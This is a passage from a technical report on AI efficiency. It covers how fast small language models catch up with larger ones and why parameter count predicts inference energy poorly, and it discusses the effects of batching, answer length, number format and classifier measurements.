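| 0.5 billion | 3.00 | 26.3% | – |
| 1 billion | 2.85 | 29.0% | 2.7 |
| 2 billion | 2.71 | 36.2% | 7.2 |
| 4 billion | 2.57 | 50.2% | 14.0 |
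| 8 billion | 2.44 | 67.8% | 17.6 |
| 16 billion | 2.32 | 81.5% | 13.7 |
| 32 billion | 2.21 | 88.9% | 7.4 |
| 64 billion | 2.10 | 92.4% | 3.5 |
| 128 billion | 1.99 | 93.8% | 1.4 |

The loss falls as steadily among the largest models in the table as among the smallest, even though the largest models' scores are nearly the same. On a harder test, with its midpoint at a loss of 2.0 instead of 2.5, the 64-billion-parameter model would score 47.3% and the 128-billion one 61.4%. The smaller model's score is 1.5% lower than the larger one's on the easier test and would be 23% lower on the harder one.

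Mislabelled questions lower the score a perfect model would get and also hide differences between good models. If 5% of the answers in the marking key are wrong, a model that is right 98% of the time scores about 93%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores about 90%. The weaker model makes two and a half times as many real mistakes but only 1.4 times as many on the leaderboard. A score well above 95% would be suspicious, because the model would have to reproduce errors in the key.

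### What "5% less utility" means

The effect of a 5% loss also depends on whether it applies to the error rate or to accuracy. For a speech recognition system that gets 5% of words wrong, a 5% increase in the error rate raises it to 5.25%, or one extra wrong word in 400. A 5% decrease in accuracy lowers it from 95% to 90.25%, which nearly doubles the errors.

Figures collected by Epoch AI in August 2025 show the same problem with language models. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5 with a reasoning version of Qwen3 30B, a small open-weight model released a week earlier.

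| Measure | GPT-5 | Qwen3 30B | Utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena (rating from people's votes) | 1,461 | 1,382 | 5% |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge questions) | 87 | 81 | 7% |
| GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) | 85 | 71 | 16% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | 69 | 53 | 23% |

Under a rule that allows a 5% loss, the small model would narrowly fail on Arena and clearly fail on the index. The Arena percentage is the least meaningful of the four, because Arena's ratings, like the text-to-image ones, have no fixed zero. The rate of progress is a better measure for Arena. The best models gained about 80 rating points a year, so 5% of GPT-5's rating, or 73 points, is about eleven months of progress.

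### How small models catch up

Later models often match earlier ones with much less computation. In image classification, AlexNet labelled 56.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly in 2012, using 1.42 billion operations per image. Desislavov and colleagues found that EfficientNet-B1 reached 79.1% in 2019 with 1.40 billion. They observed that record-setting models usually need a huge number of operations, and that a model with similar accuracy and far fewer operations follows within a couple of years.

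Xiao and colleagues tried to measure the speed of this for language models. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameter count ÷ actual parameter count

A model's effective parameter count is the size a reference model would need to reach the same score. If the models in the invented table above were the reference, a new 8-billion-parameter model that scored 88.9% would have an effective size of 32 billion and a density of 4 (32 divided by 8).

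To build a reference, Xiao and colleagues trained small models of six sizes, from 5 million to 828 million parameters, and fitted the loss as a function of size and training data. Most of these models did no better than guessing on the benchmarks, so they used larger, well-trained models to fit the relationship between loss and score. They then inverted both formulas, assuming 1 trillion training tokens, to convert a score into a parameter count.

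Xiao and colleagues measured the density of 29 open-weight language models using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. All the models were base models, not yet trained to follow instructions. Llama 1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while Gemma-2-9B and MiniCPM-3-4B, from 2024, reached about 3. The highest density so far doubled roughly every 3.3 months, a trend the researchers named the densing law. For example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, roughly matched it with about a third of the parameters. The researchers attribute the trend mainly to more and cleaner training data.

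The rate of the trend is less certain than its direction. The trend follows the best model so far, so it can never fall as more models come out. Xiao and colleagues also say that the rate changes with the benchmarks and reference models. The flat top of the score curve makes the rate less certain too, because small differences in score there become large differences in effective size. In the invented table, a model that scores 92.4% instead of 88.9% counts as twice as dense, although it gets only 3.5 more questions right in a hundred.

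The densing law doesn't seem to hold for stored facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Recall rose by about 15 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. If the law held, recall at a fixed size would also have risen by about 15 points a year, but it rose by about 1.6, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A small new model may therefore match a large old one on reasoning tests but know fewer facts, which matters if it will be used without a search tool.

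### How soon frontier scores reach one graphics card

In an August 2025 study, Epoch AI examined when models that run on a single gaming GPU match the best models of any kind. It based the limit on model size on the card's memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, has 32 GB. With weights compressed to about half a byte per parameter, and some memory left for the conversation and the software, the card holds about 40 billion parameters. The limit for the earlier RTX 4090 was 28 billion.

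Epoch AI then fitted one trend line to the best models under the limit and another to the best models overall, and measured the average gap between them in months.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.4 months |
| Arena | 12.4 months |

OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond. Seven months later, LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, which fits on a single graphics card, scored 74%.

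The method leaves little memory for long answers. When a reasoning model writes 20,000 tokens, the memory used by the conversation grows from about 6.6 GiB to 15 GiB, so the largest model that fits then has fewer than 40 billion parameters. The method also puts mixture-of-experts models at a disadvantage because the whole model, including its inactive parameters, must fit in the card's memory.

Epoch AI's later updates cover open-weight models of any size, including many far too big for one card. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. The same data includes Qwen 3.5 Flash, a hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model that would fit on an RTX 5090. It scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's combined index in February 2026. OpenAI's o3 had scored 147.3 ten months earlier, which suggests a lag of at least ten months.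 This is one model with a wide margin of error, but its score does not suggest that the gap for small models has closed.

### Why energy per point has not fallen

If every few months a smaller model can do the same job, energy use per unit of performance should fall quickly. Yang and Armour looked for this drop in their measurements of open-weight models on three machines, from a gaming GPU to an eight-GPU server. They divided each model's energy use by its average score on seven benchmarks and compared the result with the model's release date.

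Scores rose with release date, by 22–29% a year among models not using reasoning mode. Energy per score point showed no detectable trend. The fitted lines rose by 18%, 77% and 7% a year on the three machines, but all three 95% confidence intervals included no change. Differences between models were far larger than any trend. On one machine, the highest energy per point was 114 times the lowest. Yang and Armour warn that their sample has few models from before mid-2025 and isn't random.

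The results are compatible with the densing law because the two studies make different comparisons. Xiao and colleagues study how small a model can be and still reach a given score. Yang and Armour include models of every size, and developers have mostly used progress to raise scores rather than to cut energy use. In 30 cases, Yang and Armour could compare a model with a successor of the same size in the same family. Without reasoning mode, the successors scored a median of 7.6 points higher for about the same energy.

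Energy per score point changes little with this kind of progress. In the invented table, a new 8-billion-parameter model that scored 81.5% instead of 67.8% would have twice the density of its predecessor, but with the same energy use, its energy per point would be only 17% lower. To save more, the user would have to switch to a smaller new model that matches the old score.

The best energy per point improved by a factor of 5 to 32 compared with the oldest models tested, depending on the machine. We would expect some of that improvement from testing more models, since the best of a large group usually beats the best of a small one. Someone who picks the efficient models can still benefit, even when the average release is no more efficient than before.

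*The Price of Progress* (2025) similarly finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from models that cost more to run. Prices also reflect competition and better hardware, so a tenfold fall in price doesn't mean a tenfold fall in energy use.

### Are small models tuned to the tests?

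Small models may look better on benchmarks than they are in use. Developers can choose training data that resembles a popular test, or test questions and answers can end up in the training text by accident (contamination). Xiao and colleagues left out instruction-trained models partly for this reason, and they acknowledge that some base models may have the same problem. Epoch AI warns that small open models are more likely than others to be optimised for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer than it reports.

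Benchmarks with private questions offer a partial check. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks from 2026, found that open models were 4–6 months behind the best closed models on public tests but 8–10 months behind on private ones. We would expect this if developers tune open models to public tests, but it isn't proof, because the private tests may also measure different skills. The analysis also covers open models of all sizes, not just small ones. Epoch AI's longer lag on Arena, where voters write their own questions, fits the same explanation but could also reflect voters' preferences.

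A single benchmark can be misleading. In Epoch AI's data, Tencent's 4-billion-parameter Hunyuan-4B scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 60%. On MMLU-Pro, Hunyuan-4B scored 52% and Claude scored 77%. Hunyuan-4B could have matched Claude on only one of the tests because of tuning, or because it reasons well but knows few facts.

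Yang and Armour reduced the risk by including recent questions, such as those from the 2026 round of a mathematics competition, which older models can't have seen in training. But the newest models they tested date from August 2026 and may have seen those questions too.

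## Why parameter count is a weak guide to energy use

A model's size affects how much energy it uses per answer, but so do the number of parameters used for each token, the length of the answer, the chip's number format and how many other requests the chip is processing. Any of these can change energy use more than halving the model's size would.

Most of the measurements in this section come from Chung and colleagues, who tested 46 models on seven tasks. They used two Nvidia data-centre GPUs, the H100 and the newer B200, and ran 1,858 configurations, varying settings such as batch size and the number of GPUs.

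### How a chip turns a request into joules

A chip's power has two parts. Dynamic power comes from doing arithmetic and moving data, and it drops to zero when there is no work. The chip draws static power whenever it is switched on, because current leaks through the circuits, the memory needs constant refreshing and the clock signal keeps running. According to *Energy Calculus* (2026), Nvidia's A100 draws 40–60 W at idle and 300–400 W at full load. A chip that is 10% busy therefore draws much more than 10% of its full power.

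Suppose a chip has 100 W of static power and adds 300 W of dynamic power when it is fully busy. A job that keeps it fully busy for 10 seconds uses 4,000 J, of which 1,000 J is static. If the same job runs at a tenth of the chip's capacity, it takes 100 seconds. The dynamic energy is still 3,000 J, but the static energy rises to 10,000 J, so the job uses 13,000 J, more than three times as much for the same arithmetic.

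A chip's idle power doesn't depend on the size of the model it holds. In *The Model Parking Tax*, Vadari (2026) found that filling up to 64 GB of an H100's memory changed its power by less than 1 W. The H100 drew 72 W with nothing running and 122 W once a program had started using it, because its clock then jumps to full speed and stays there. In the same two states, a B200 drew 182 W and 234 W. A B200 that holds a model ready for an hour without receiving a request therefore uses about 842,000 J. That is enough for Qwen 3 32B to write about 8,900 chat answers, at the 95 J per answer that Chung and colleagues measured.

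A chip's speed is limited by its arithmetic or its memory traffic, whichever is slower. A language model handles a request in two phases, prefill and decode. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic if the prompt is long. In decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, and the chip fetches the active parameters from memory again for every token. *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) found that memory traffic limited decode speed at small batch sizes for every model tested, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

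A dense model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 GB. An H100 can read about 3,350 GB a second from its memory, so fetching the parameters once takes about 19 milliseconds, and a single user can get at most about 52 tokens a second. The arithmetic units are nearly idle for most of that time, but the chip still draws static power. With 64 requests in progress, the chip fetches the parameters once and uses them for 64 tokens.

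Other parts of the machine can also slow the GPU. When a request includes an image or a video, the CPU has to split and convert it before the GPU can start. Chung and colleagues found that requests with images used 1.1 to 5.2 times as much energy per token as text alone, and requests with video used 1.3 to 15 times as much. With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, the CPU prepared videos so slowly that the GPU ran small batches even though it had memory for larger ones, and a faster GPU would have been idle for even more of the time.

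### Batch size

The three- to fivefold saving from larger batches comes mainly from sharing static power and memory traffic among more requests. The saving shrinks as the chip nears full use. Chung and colleagues found that Qwen 3 Coder, with 30 billion parameters, was close to its limit on one B200 at a batch size of about 512. DeepSeek R1, a much larger model on eight B200s, was still improving at the largest batch that fitted in memory. Larger batches also slow down answers, because the chip has more work to do between one token and the next.

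Yang and Armour ran seven configurations of language models on an eight-GPU server, one request at a time. Energy per token was 6.6 times higher on average than in saturated serving, ranging from 2.9 to 18.5 times higher in individual cases. The server generated tokens 11 times more slowly, but its power fell by a factor of only 1.5.

How much energy batching saves depends on the starting batch size. *TokenPowerBench* (2025) reports that a 70-billion-parameter model used only about 25% less energy per token when the batch size rose from 32 to 256. A batch of 32 already spread much of the chip's fixed energy use across requests.

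Model size predicts energy best when the chip handles one request at a time. In Yang and Armour's one-at-a-time runs, energy per token rose with the number of active parameters, from 9.8 J at 12 billion to 33 J at 70 billion. Dos Santos Ferreira, Lawrence and Paleyes (2026) ran four language models without batching on five machines, from a virtual machine to a supercomputer node, in *Optimising for Energy Efficiency and Performance in Machine Learning*. Averaged over the machines, tokens per joule fell with parameter count, following a power law. The formula da Silva Barros and colleagues used to estimate energy from size is also based partly on text generators given one prompt at a time.

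The pattern comes from only four models and didn't hold on every machine. On the supercomputer node, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 generated 1.7 times as many tokens per joule as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Batching also affected efficiency far more than size did. On the server, Gemma 3 generated 38 times as many tokens per joule at a batch size of 831 as at a batch size of one. Without batching, it was only 1.6 times as efficient there as Llama 3.1, a model twice its size.

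A large model that runs in batches can use less energy than a small one that doesn't. Delavande and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 used 0.12 Wh per request when a standard software library ran requests one at a time. With a serving program that batches requests as they arrive, the 70-billion-parameter version used as little as 0.024 Wh per request, a fifth as much, although it needed four H100s. The serving program also has other optimisations, so batching doesn't explain the whole difference.

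Larger batches save energy for some models but not others. In *Batching for Green AI*, Yarally, Cruz and colleagues (2023) sent steady streams of images to five classifiers on an older gaming GPU. AlexNet and ConvNext generally used less energy per image in larger batches, but DenseNet was most efficient with small ones, and batch size made almost no difference to ShuffleNetV2. At low traffic, waiting for a batch to fill delayed some answers by 1 to 15 seconds.

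### Total and active parameters

Chung and colleagues compared five models from the Qwen 3 family on hard science questions. Among the three dense models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, energy per token rose with size. The mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters uses only 3 billion of them for each token, and its energy per token was 3.56 times lower than that of the dense 32-billion model. Based on total parameters, we would have expected the two to use nearly the same energy per token.

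Active parameters are a better guide here but still a poor one. The dense model uses about 11 times as many parameters per token as the mixture-of-experts model, so the energy gap would have been about 11-fold if energy were proportional to active parameters. The largest model in the comparison has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. It used more energy per token than the dense 32-billion-parameter model, despite having fewer active parameters, because it needs more GPUs to hold all its parameters. Each extra GPU draws static power, and the GPUs spend time passing data to one another.

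How well a model fits in a chip's memory can affect its energy use more than its total or active parameter count. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters, about 5 billion of them active. On a single H100, which has 80 GB of memory, the model leaves so little space that Chung and colleagues could run only 64 requests at once. With two H100s they could run 2,048, and the lowest energy per token they reached fell by 68%. A single B200, which has 180 GB, could run 3,072 requests at once, and a second chip only added overhead. In general, adding chips saved energy only when it made room for larger batches. At a fixed batch size, adding chips always raised energy per token on the B200 and nearly always did on the H100.

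If a model doesn't fit in the GPU's memory, the operator can keep some of its parameters in the CPU's memory and send them to the GPU as needed. Yang and Armour ran two large models this way on a single chip. The models used 1.8 to 7.2 times as much energy per token as we would expect from their active parameter counts, probably because the chip spent much of its time waiting for parameters to arrive.

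### Answer length

Qwen 3 32B used 23 times as much energy per answer on hard problems as in conversation, with the same parameters. Most of the difference comes from the number of tokens, and the rest from memory.

While a model writes an answer, the chip stores information about every earlier token in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to process the text again. This cache grows with every token, so long answers affect energy in two more ways. Each new token takes more memory traffic because the model refers back to a longer text, and the batch shrinks because fewer answers fit in memory together. For Qwen 3 32B on one B200, the largest batch was 512 in conversation and 128 on the hard problems.

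Chung and colleagues measured conversation at both batch sizes, so we can separate the effects.

| Cause | Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| More tokens per answer | 7,035 against 627 | 11.2 |
| More work and memory per token | 0.312 J against 0.209 J, both at batch size 128 | 1.49 |
| Smaller batch | 0.209 J at batch size 128 against 0.151 J at 512, both in conversation | 1.38 |
| All three multiplied | 2,192 J against 95 J | about 23 |

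Multiplying the 0.151 J per token from conversation by 7,035 tokens gives about 1,060 J, less than half the measured figure. A model's energy-per-token value from one task can therefore be badly wrong for another. Across the language models that Chung and colleagues tested, an answer to a hard problem used 4,625 J on average and a chat answer used 184 J, a 25-fold difference.

Tokens near the end of a long answer use more energy than those near the beginning. Yang and Armour ran four configurations in reasoning mode with a limit of 128,000 tokens per answer. Energy per token was 2.0 to 4.9 times higher in the last 8,000 tokens than in the first 8,000. By then, the KV cache had filled the memory, which reduced the number of answers in progress to 19–37% of its initial level, but the GPUs still drew 78–94% of their initial power.

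### Steps and resolution in image and video generators

Most of today's image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. The whole network runs at every step, so the same model does about twice as much work in 50 steps as in 25. A bigger picture adds work to each step, and a video adds many frames.

Energy per image varied 20-fold among the image generators that Chung and colleagues measured. Hunyuan-DiT 1.2, with 1.5 billion parameters, used more energy than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 8.1 billion. They attribute this largely to the number of steps, which was 50 for Hunyuan-DiT and 28 for Stable Diffusion. But Hunyuan-DiT took only 1.8 times as many steps, while Stable Diffusion has 5.4 times as many parameters, so the energy per step must also depend on something other than size, such as the network's design or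 how fully it uses the chip.

Resolution can have a similar effect in video generation. CogVideoX 1.5 has 5 billion parameters and used more energy per video than Wan 2.1, which has 14 billion. Each CogVideoX frame has 2.6 times as many pixels as a Wan frame (768 × 1360 compared with 480 × 832). Across all the video generators, one video took between 26,000 J and 1.16 million J, and the higher figure is about 322 Wh, or more than six full charges of a 50 Wh laptop battery.

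Chung and colleagues ran each generator with its default settings, but users can often change the number of steps, the resolution or the video length. These choices can change a model's energy use several-fold, usually with some change in quality.

### Number format

Developers usually release language models in a 16-bit format called BF16, and many also publish versions in an 8-bit format called FP8. Chung and colleagues found that whether FP8 saves energy depends on batch size, even though it halves the memory the parameters need and recent GPUs can do more 8-bit than 16-bit arithmetic per second.

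| Batch size | Comparisons in which FP8 used less energy | Median energy compared with BF16 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8–16 | 0 of 7 | 30% more | 13% to 56% more |
| 17–64 | 6 of 13 | 1% more | 12% less to 32% more |
| 65–256 | 11 of 12 | 11% less | 29% less to no change |

FP8 adds work because the chip has to convert and rescale numbers before and after the main calculation, which moves a lot of data for little arithmetic. In large batches, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so the faster format saves more than the conversions use. Small batches are limited by other things, so faster arithmetic saves little, while the conversions still take time and energy. FP8 also needed larger batches to save energy than to save time. At batch sizes of 17 to 64, it was faster in 11 of 13 comparisons but used less energy in only 6.

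Yang and Armour found a larger and more consistent saving under saturated serving. They compared 28 pairs of configurations that differed only in number format, FP8 or BF16. The FP8 version used less energy in 27 of the pairs, and 0.73 times as much on average. Benchmark scores barely changed, with a median difference of −0.15 points for FP8.

Both studies found that FP8 saves energy when many requests run together. Yang and Armour allowed at least 256 requests at once, near or beyond the top of Chung and colleagues' range. Their saving is still larger than the 11% in the table, probably in part because Chung and colleagues compared the formats at the same batch size. Yang and Armour let the serving program set the batch size, so it could use the memory that FP8 frees to run more requests together. The machines and models also differ, and Yang and Armour's saving varied from 16% on a gaming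 GPU to 31% on a workstation GPU.

*TokenPowerBench* reports a saving of roughly 30% for FP8 with Llama 3 405B, also in tests with heavy loads.

Results from lightly loaded chips are very different. Delavande and colleagues tested several formats on an H100 with one request at a time. During prefill, moving from 32-bit numbers to smaller formats cut GPU energy by up to a factor of four for the larger models. During decode, 16-bit formats made little difference, and the 8-bit integer format int8 often used two to three times as much energy per token as 32-bit numbers. The software had to unpack the int8 numbers before using them, which added many small jobs with gaps between them. The chip drew around 120 W in the gaps, close to what Vadari measured on an idle H100 with a program loaded.

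Energy use can also depend on the compression method, even when the number of bits per parameter is the same. *Towards Green AI* (2026) compares several ways of compressing a language model to 4 bits. GPTQ was the most energy-efficient at nearly every batch size, while HQQ and Quanto were the least efficient. All three store a parameter in the same amount of space, so the difference can't be predicted from the parameter count or the file size.

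### How well the stand-ins predict energy

Few people can measure a model's energy use themselves. Correlation is the usual test of how well a published number, such as parameter count, can replace that measurement. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together exactly, and 0 means that they have no consistent relation. A rank correlation compares only how the two quantities order the models.

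| Stand-in | Models tested | Correlation with measured energy |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1,200 image classifiers | 0.66 |
| Arithmetic operations | 1,200 image classifiers | 0.87 |
| Activations | 1,200 image classifiers | 0.90 |
| Active parameters | Open-weight language models | 0.28–0.52 (rank) |
| Generated tokens | Open-weight language models | 0.70–0.79 (rank) |

The image results come from Yang and colleagues. The language-model results come from Yang and Armour, who give a range because they repeated the test on three machines.

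Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) explained in *The Efficiency Misnomer* how parameter count can mislead in either direction. The Universal Transformer, a language model, reuses the same parameters in every layer, so it has few parameters but does as much arithmetic as if each layer had its own. The Switch Transformer is a mixture-of-experts model, so it has a great many parameters but does little arithmetic per token. The Universal Transformer therefore looks more efficient than the Switch Transformer when quality is plotted against parameter count, but less efficient when quality is plotted against operations or speed.

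Dos Santos Ferreira and colleagues produced the same effect within a single image model by changing its stride, the distance a filter moves between positions. A larger stride means fewer positions and less arithmetic. Raising it from two to seven cut operations several-fold and energy by roughly a tenth without changing the filters' parameter count. When they only added identical layers to a simpler network, parameters, operations, time and energy all rose in proportion. Parameter count works well for comparing versions of one design under the same conditions, but leaderboards rarely list models that similar.

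Schwartz and colleagues recommended operation counts in 2019 because they don't depend on the hardware. In an experiment published a year later, a set of image classifiers each ran 50,000 times on a single image. The correlation between operations and energy was only 0.29 across different designs, but almost exactly 1 among versions of one design, VGG.

Yang and colleagues criticise that experiment for using a batch size of one. Using full batches, they found a correlation of 0.87, so operation counts are probably a better guide than the 2020 result suggested, at least for ranking image classifiers on a busy chip.

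Converting operations into joules is less reliable. The usual method divides the operation count by the number of operations the chip can do per joule at its advertised peak. A chip that can do 30 trillion operations a second at 300 W does 100 billion operations per joule, so the estimate for a classifier that needs 10 billion operations per image is 0.1 J. Yang and colleagues found that such estimates were typically about three times too low, and nearly 40 times too low in the worst case, so the classifier would typically use about 0.3 J and could use nearly 4 J. Chips rarely reach their peak speed because they spend part of the time moving data. An indirect measure such as operation count can therefore rank models roughly correctly and still give a poor estimate of how much energy they use.

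**Activations.** Activations are the intermediate results that an image classifier's layers pass to one another. The chip has to write them to memory and read them back, so counting them gives a rough measure of memory traffic, which operation counts don't include. This is a likely reason activations had the highest correlation in the image study, though their lead over operations was small.

For language models, the number of generated tokens was a much better guide to energy use than the number of active parameters, as we would expect from the effect of answer length. Even so, in 18–24% of pairs, the configuration that generated fewer tokens used more energy. Guessing would get half of the pairs wrong. Yang and Armour don't give the same figure for active parameters, but if the data were normally distributed, rank correlations of 0.28–0.52 would mean that 32–41% of pairs were in the wrong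 order. The same conversion gives 20–25% for tokens, close to the measured range.

The number of tokens and the energy per token vary almost independently. Across Yang and Armour's configurations, the 90th-percentile token count was 6 to 14 times the 10th-percentile count, depending on the machine, and energy per token varied by a factor of 3 to 10. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-E2B generated nearly the same number of tokens on a gaming GPU, but one used 23 times as much energy as the other.

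Much of the success of token counts in predicting energy use comes from separating models in reasoning mode, which produce far more tokens, from the rest. Within either group, energy per token mattered about as much as the number of tokens. When Yang and Armour replaced energy with token counts, only 10 of the 25 configurations on their score–energy frontiers stayed on the frontier, so the errors are large enough to change which models look efficient.

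## Measurements of image and text classifiers

Classifiers are the easiest models to compare. Each photograph or document gets one label, so answer length hardly varies, and the label is either right or wrong.

### Twelve hundred image classifiers

Yang and Armour (2025), in *The Hidden Joules*, measured the inference energy of 1,200 models that classify ImageNet photographs, the largest test of its kind. The detailed figures come from the 2024 preprint, which they wrote with Karel Adámek. They ran the models on two chips with two software libraries and compared energy with accuracy on six test sets. They ran each model at the batch size that suited it best, because a single batch size would have favoured some designs over others.

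The most demanding models use about 10,000 times as much energy per image as the least demanding. Accuracy rises quickly with energy at first and then very slowly. Starting from models that are right about 40% of the time, a tenfold increase in energy raises accuracy to about 80%, a second raises it to 87% and a third to 90%. The table sets the starting models' energy to 1.

| Energy per image | Accuracy | Wrong labels per 100 images | Extra energy per extra correct label |
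|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60 | – |
| 10 | 80% | 20 | 22.5 |
| 100 | 87% | 13 | about 1,300 |
| 1,000 | 90% | 10 | 30,000 |

The last column shows the added energy divided by the added share of correct labels. Labeling one more photograph correctly takes over 1,000 times as much energy in the last step as in the first. But the last step removes almost a quarter of the remaining errors, so a user for whom mistakes have serious consequences might want it.

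### What the fitted curve means

The preprint describes this pattern with a doubly logarithmic curve, in which accuracy rises with the logarithm of the logarithm of energy. Each tenfold increase in energy adds fewer points of accuracy than the one before, whereas on an ordinary logarithmic curve it would add the same number. The energy needed to reach a given accuracy is therefore an exponential of an exponential of that accuracy.

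Here is a curve of this type that roughly matches the four points in the table:

accuracy (%) ≈ 80 + 8.7 × ln(n + 0.01)

Here n is the number of tenfold increases in energy from the starting point, so it is a logarithm of energy. For n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the formula gives 40%, 80%, 86% and 90%. Reaching 95% would require an n of about 5.6, or roughly 400 times as much energy as the 90% models use, and reaching 100% would require an n of about 10.

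The preprint extends its fitted curve to 100% and gets 207 MWh per image. Desislavov and colleagues estimate that the average American used about 80 MWh in 2019, including transport and heating, so labelling one image would take as much energy as that person uses in about two and a half years.

The figure shows how sharply the curve bends, but it isn't a prediction. Changing 8.7 to 8.0 in the formula above moves the curve by less than one point at the three higher accuracies and by about three points at the lowest, but it raises the energy needed for 100% accuracy more than 150-fold. Two curves that fit the existing models about equally well can therefore give very different energy estimates for a model that doesn't exist. Perfect accuracy is also the wrong target, because some ImageNet labels are wrong. The curve describes designs that existed when the study was done, and a better design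 would shift the whole curve, as newer designs have done several times since AlexNet.

### Picture size and software

Two of the causes of the spread have little to do with parameter count.

The amount of computation an image classifier does depends partly on the size of the picture. Classifiers resize every photograph to a fixed number of pixels, commonly 224 × 224 or 384 × 384, and the larger format has 2.9 times as many pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture, so it does about 2.9 times as much arithmetic at the larger size with the same parameters. Larger pictures often improve accuracy because small details survive the resizing. Desislavov and colleagues found that parameters and operations tend to rise together across published models, which they attribute to designers giving bigger networks bigger pictures. This pattern does not hold when a user runs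 one network at two picture sizes, and a leaderboard that lists only parameters would show the same number for both.

The software matters even more. TensorRT, an Nvidia library, converts a trained model to suit a particular chip, for example by merging operations that the chip can do in one step. In the preprint's measurements, models used about four times less energy with TensorRT than with the other library. Near the top of the accuracy curve, a user could use this saving to run a larger model on the same energy as before and gain roughly two points of accuracy. Someone who already runs a classifier may save more energy by changing the software, without losing accuracy, than by switching to a slightly smaller model.

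Energy savings measured on one chip don't always occur on another. *The Energy Efficiency Paradox* covers 15 image classifiers on two consumer graphics cards, at batch sizes of 1, 8 and 32. It reports that lightweight networks drew more power than ResNets, an older and heavier family. A lightweight network may still use less energy per image if it processes each image faster.

### Has energy per image grown over time?

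According to the lay summary of *The Hidden Joules*, newer models tend to use much more energy for slightly better accuracy. Desislavov and colleagues had been more optimistic in 2021, concluding that models in general use could keep improving at nearly constant energy. They based this on data from 94 models, mostly image classifiers and the rest language models tested on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. Energy use grew exponentially among each year's highest-scoring models in both groups, but it was almost flat across all the image classifiers.

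Desislavov and colleagues estimated energy use rather than measuring it. They divided the number of arithmetic operations a model needs for one input by the number that Nvidia chips could do per joule in the year the model came out, after lowering the advertised speeds of recent chips to more realistic levels. Even so, this kind of estimate can't capture how fully a particular network uses a particular chip.

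The choice of chip probably explains more of the disagreement. Suppose a 2021 model needs four times as many operations as a 2017 model, and chips became four times as efficient in between. Desislavov and colleagues would report the same energy for both models, but the newer one would use about four times as much on the same chip. Their flat line from 2012 to 2021 includes about nine years of hardware progress, which makes it useful for studying the history of AI's electricity use. *The Hidden Joules* holds the hardware fixed, as someone choosing a model for a chip they already own would need.

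The two studies agree that accuracy gains at the top of the range take far more computation. Desislavov and colleagues list EfficientNet-L2, which reached 90.2% on ImageNet in 2021 and needs 1,040 billion operations per image, and NoisyStudent-B1, which reached 81.5% in 2019 and needs 1.4 billion. The larger model does over 700 times as much work for 8.7 more points. NoisyStudent-B1 scored higher than EfficientNet-B1, which reached 79.1% with the same number of operations, because its developers trained it on extra images. Extra training data raises the energy used in training but not the energy used per image afterwards.

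Direct measurements of five classifiers by Yarally and colleagues also show energy use rising. In order of publication, energy use had risen by 131% since AlexNet, and accuracy by 35%. The improvement in accuracy is larger than that percentage suggests. AlexNet labels about 56 photographs in a hundred correctly, so a 35% improvement means about 76, and wrong labels fall by nearly half, from 44 to 24. Five models are too few to establish a trend, though, and another five from the same years could have shown a different increase.

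### Text: specialised and general-purpose models in 2023

For text, the main choice is often between a specialised classifier and a general-purpose language model. A specialised classifier has been trained for one job, such as deciding whether a review is positive. A general-purpose language model can attempt the same job if the user describes it in a prompt, which is called zero-shot use when the prompt contains no worked examples.

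In *Power Hungry Processing*, Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell (2023) made the first broad comparison of specialised and general-purpose models. They ran 88 models on ten tasks, feeding each model 1,000 inputs from each of three datasets and repeating every run ten times. The specialised models were mostly the eight most downloaded for each task on Hugging Face. The eight general-purpose models came from the Flan-T5 and BLOOMz families and had 222 million to 11 billion parameters.

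Among the specialised models, the task affected energy use more than the size did. Labelling a text took about 7 J on average and labelling an image about 25 J. Generating ten tokens of text took about 170 J, and generating a picture took over 10,000 J.

The general-purpose models used much more energy than specialised ones for the same classification. Luccioni and colleagues report the comparison as carbon emissions per 1,000 queries. A BERT model that rates the sentiment of a text emitted 0.32 g, while Flan-T5-XL emitted 2.66 g (8 times as much) and BLOOMz-7B emitted 4.67 g (15 times as much). Size explains only part of the gap. When finding the answer to a question in a passage, a large BERT model emitted 0.70 g and Flan-T5-base emitted 2.36 g, although Flan-T5-base has fewer parameters. Luccioni and colleagues explain that a two-label classifier chooses between two options, while a general-purpose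 model generates its answer as text, choosing from its whole vocabulary. The gap was smaller for summarisation, where both kinds of model generate text.

These figures come from models dating from 2023 or earlier, all tested one input at a time, which is the least efficient way to use a large chip. The tests used only one of the server's eight A100 GPUs, but the readings include the idle power of the other seven, which together would draw 280–420 W, about as much as one busy A100. This inflates every figure, but it inflates the small models' figures by a larger factor because they draw less power themselves. The true ratio between general-purpose and specialised models on that machine was therefore probably larger than the reported one.

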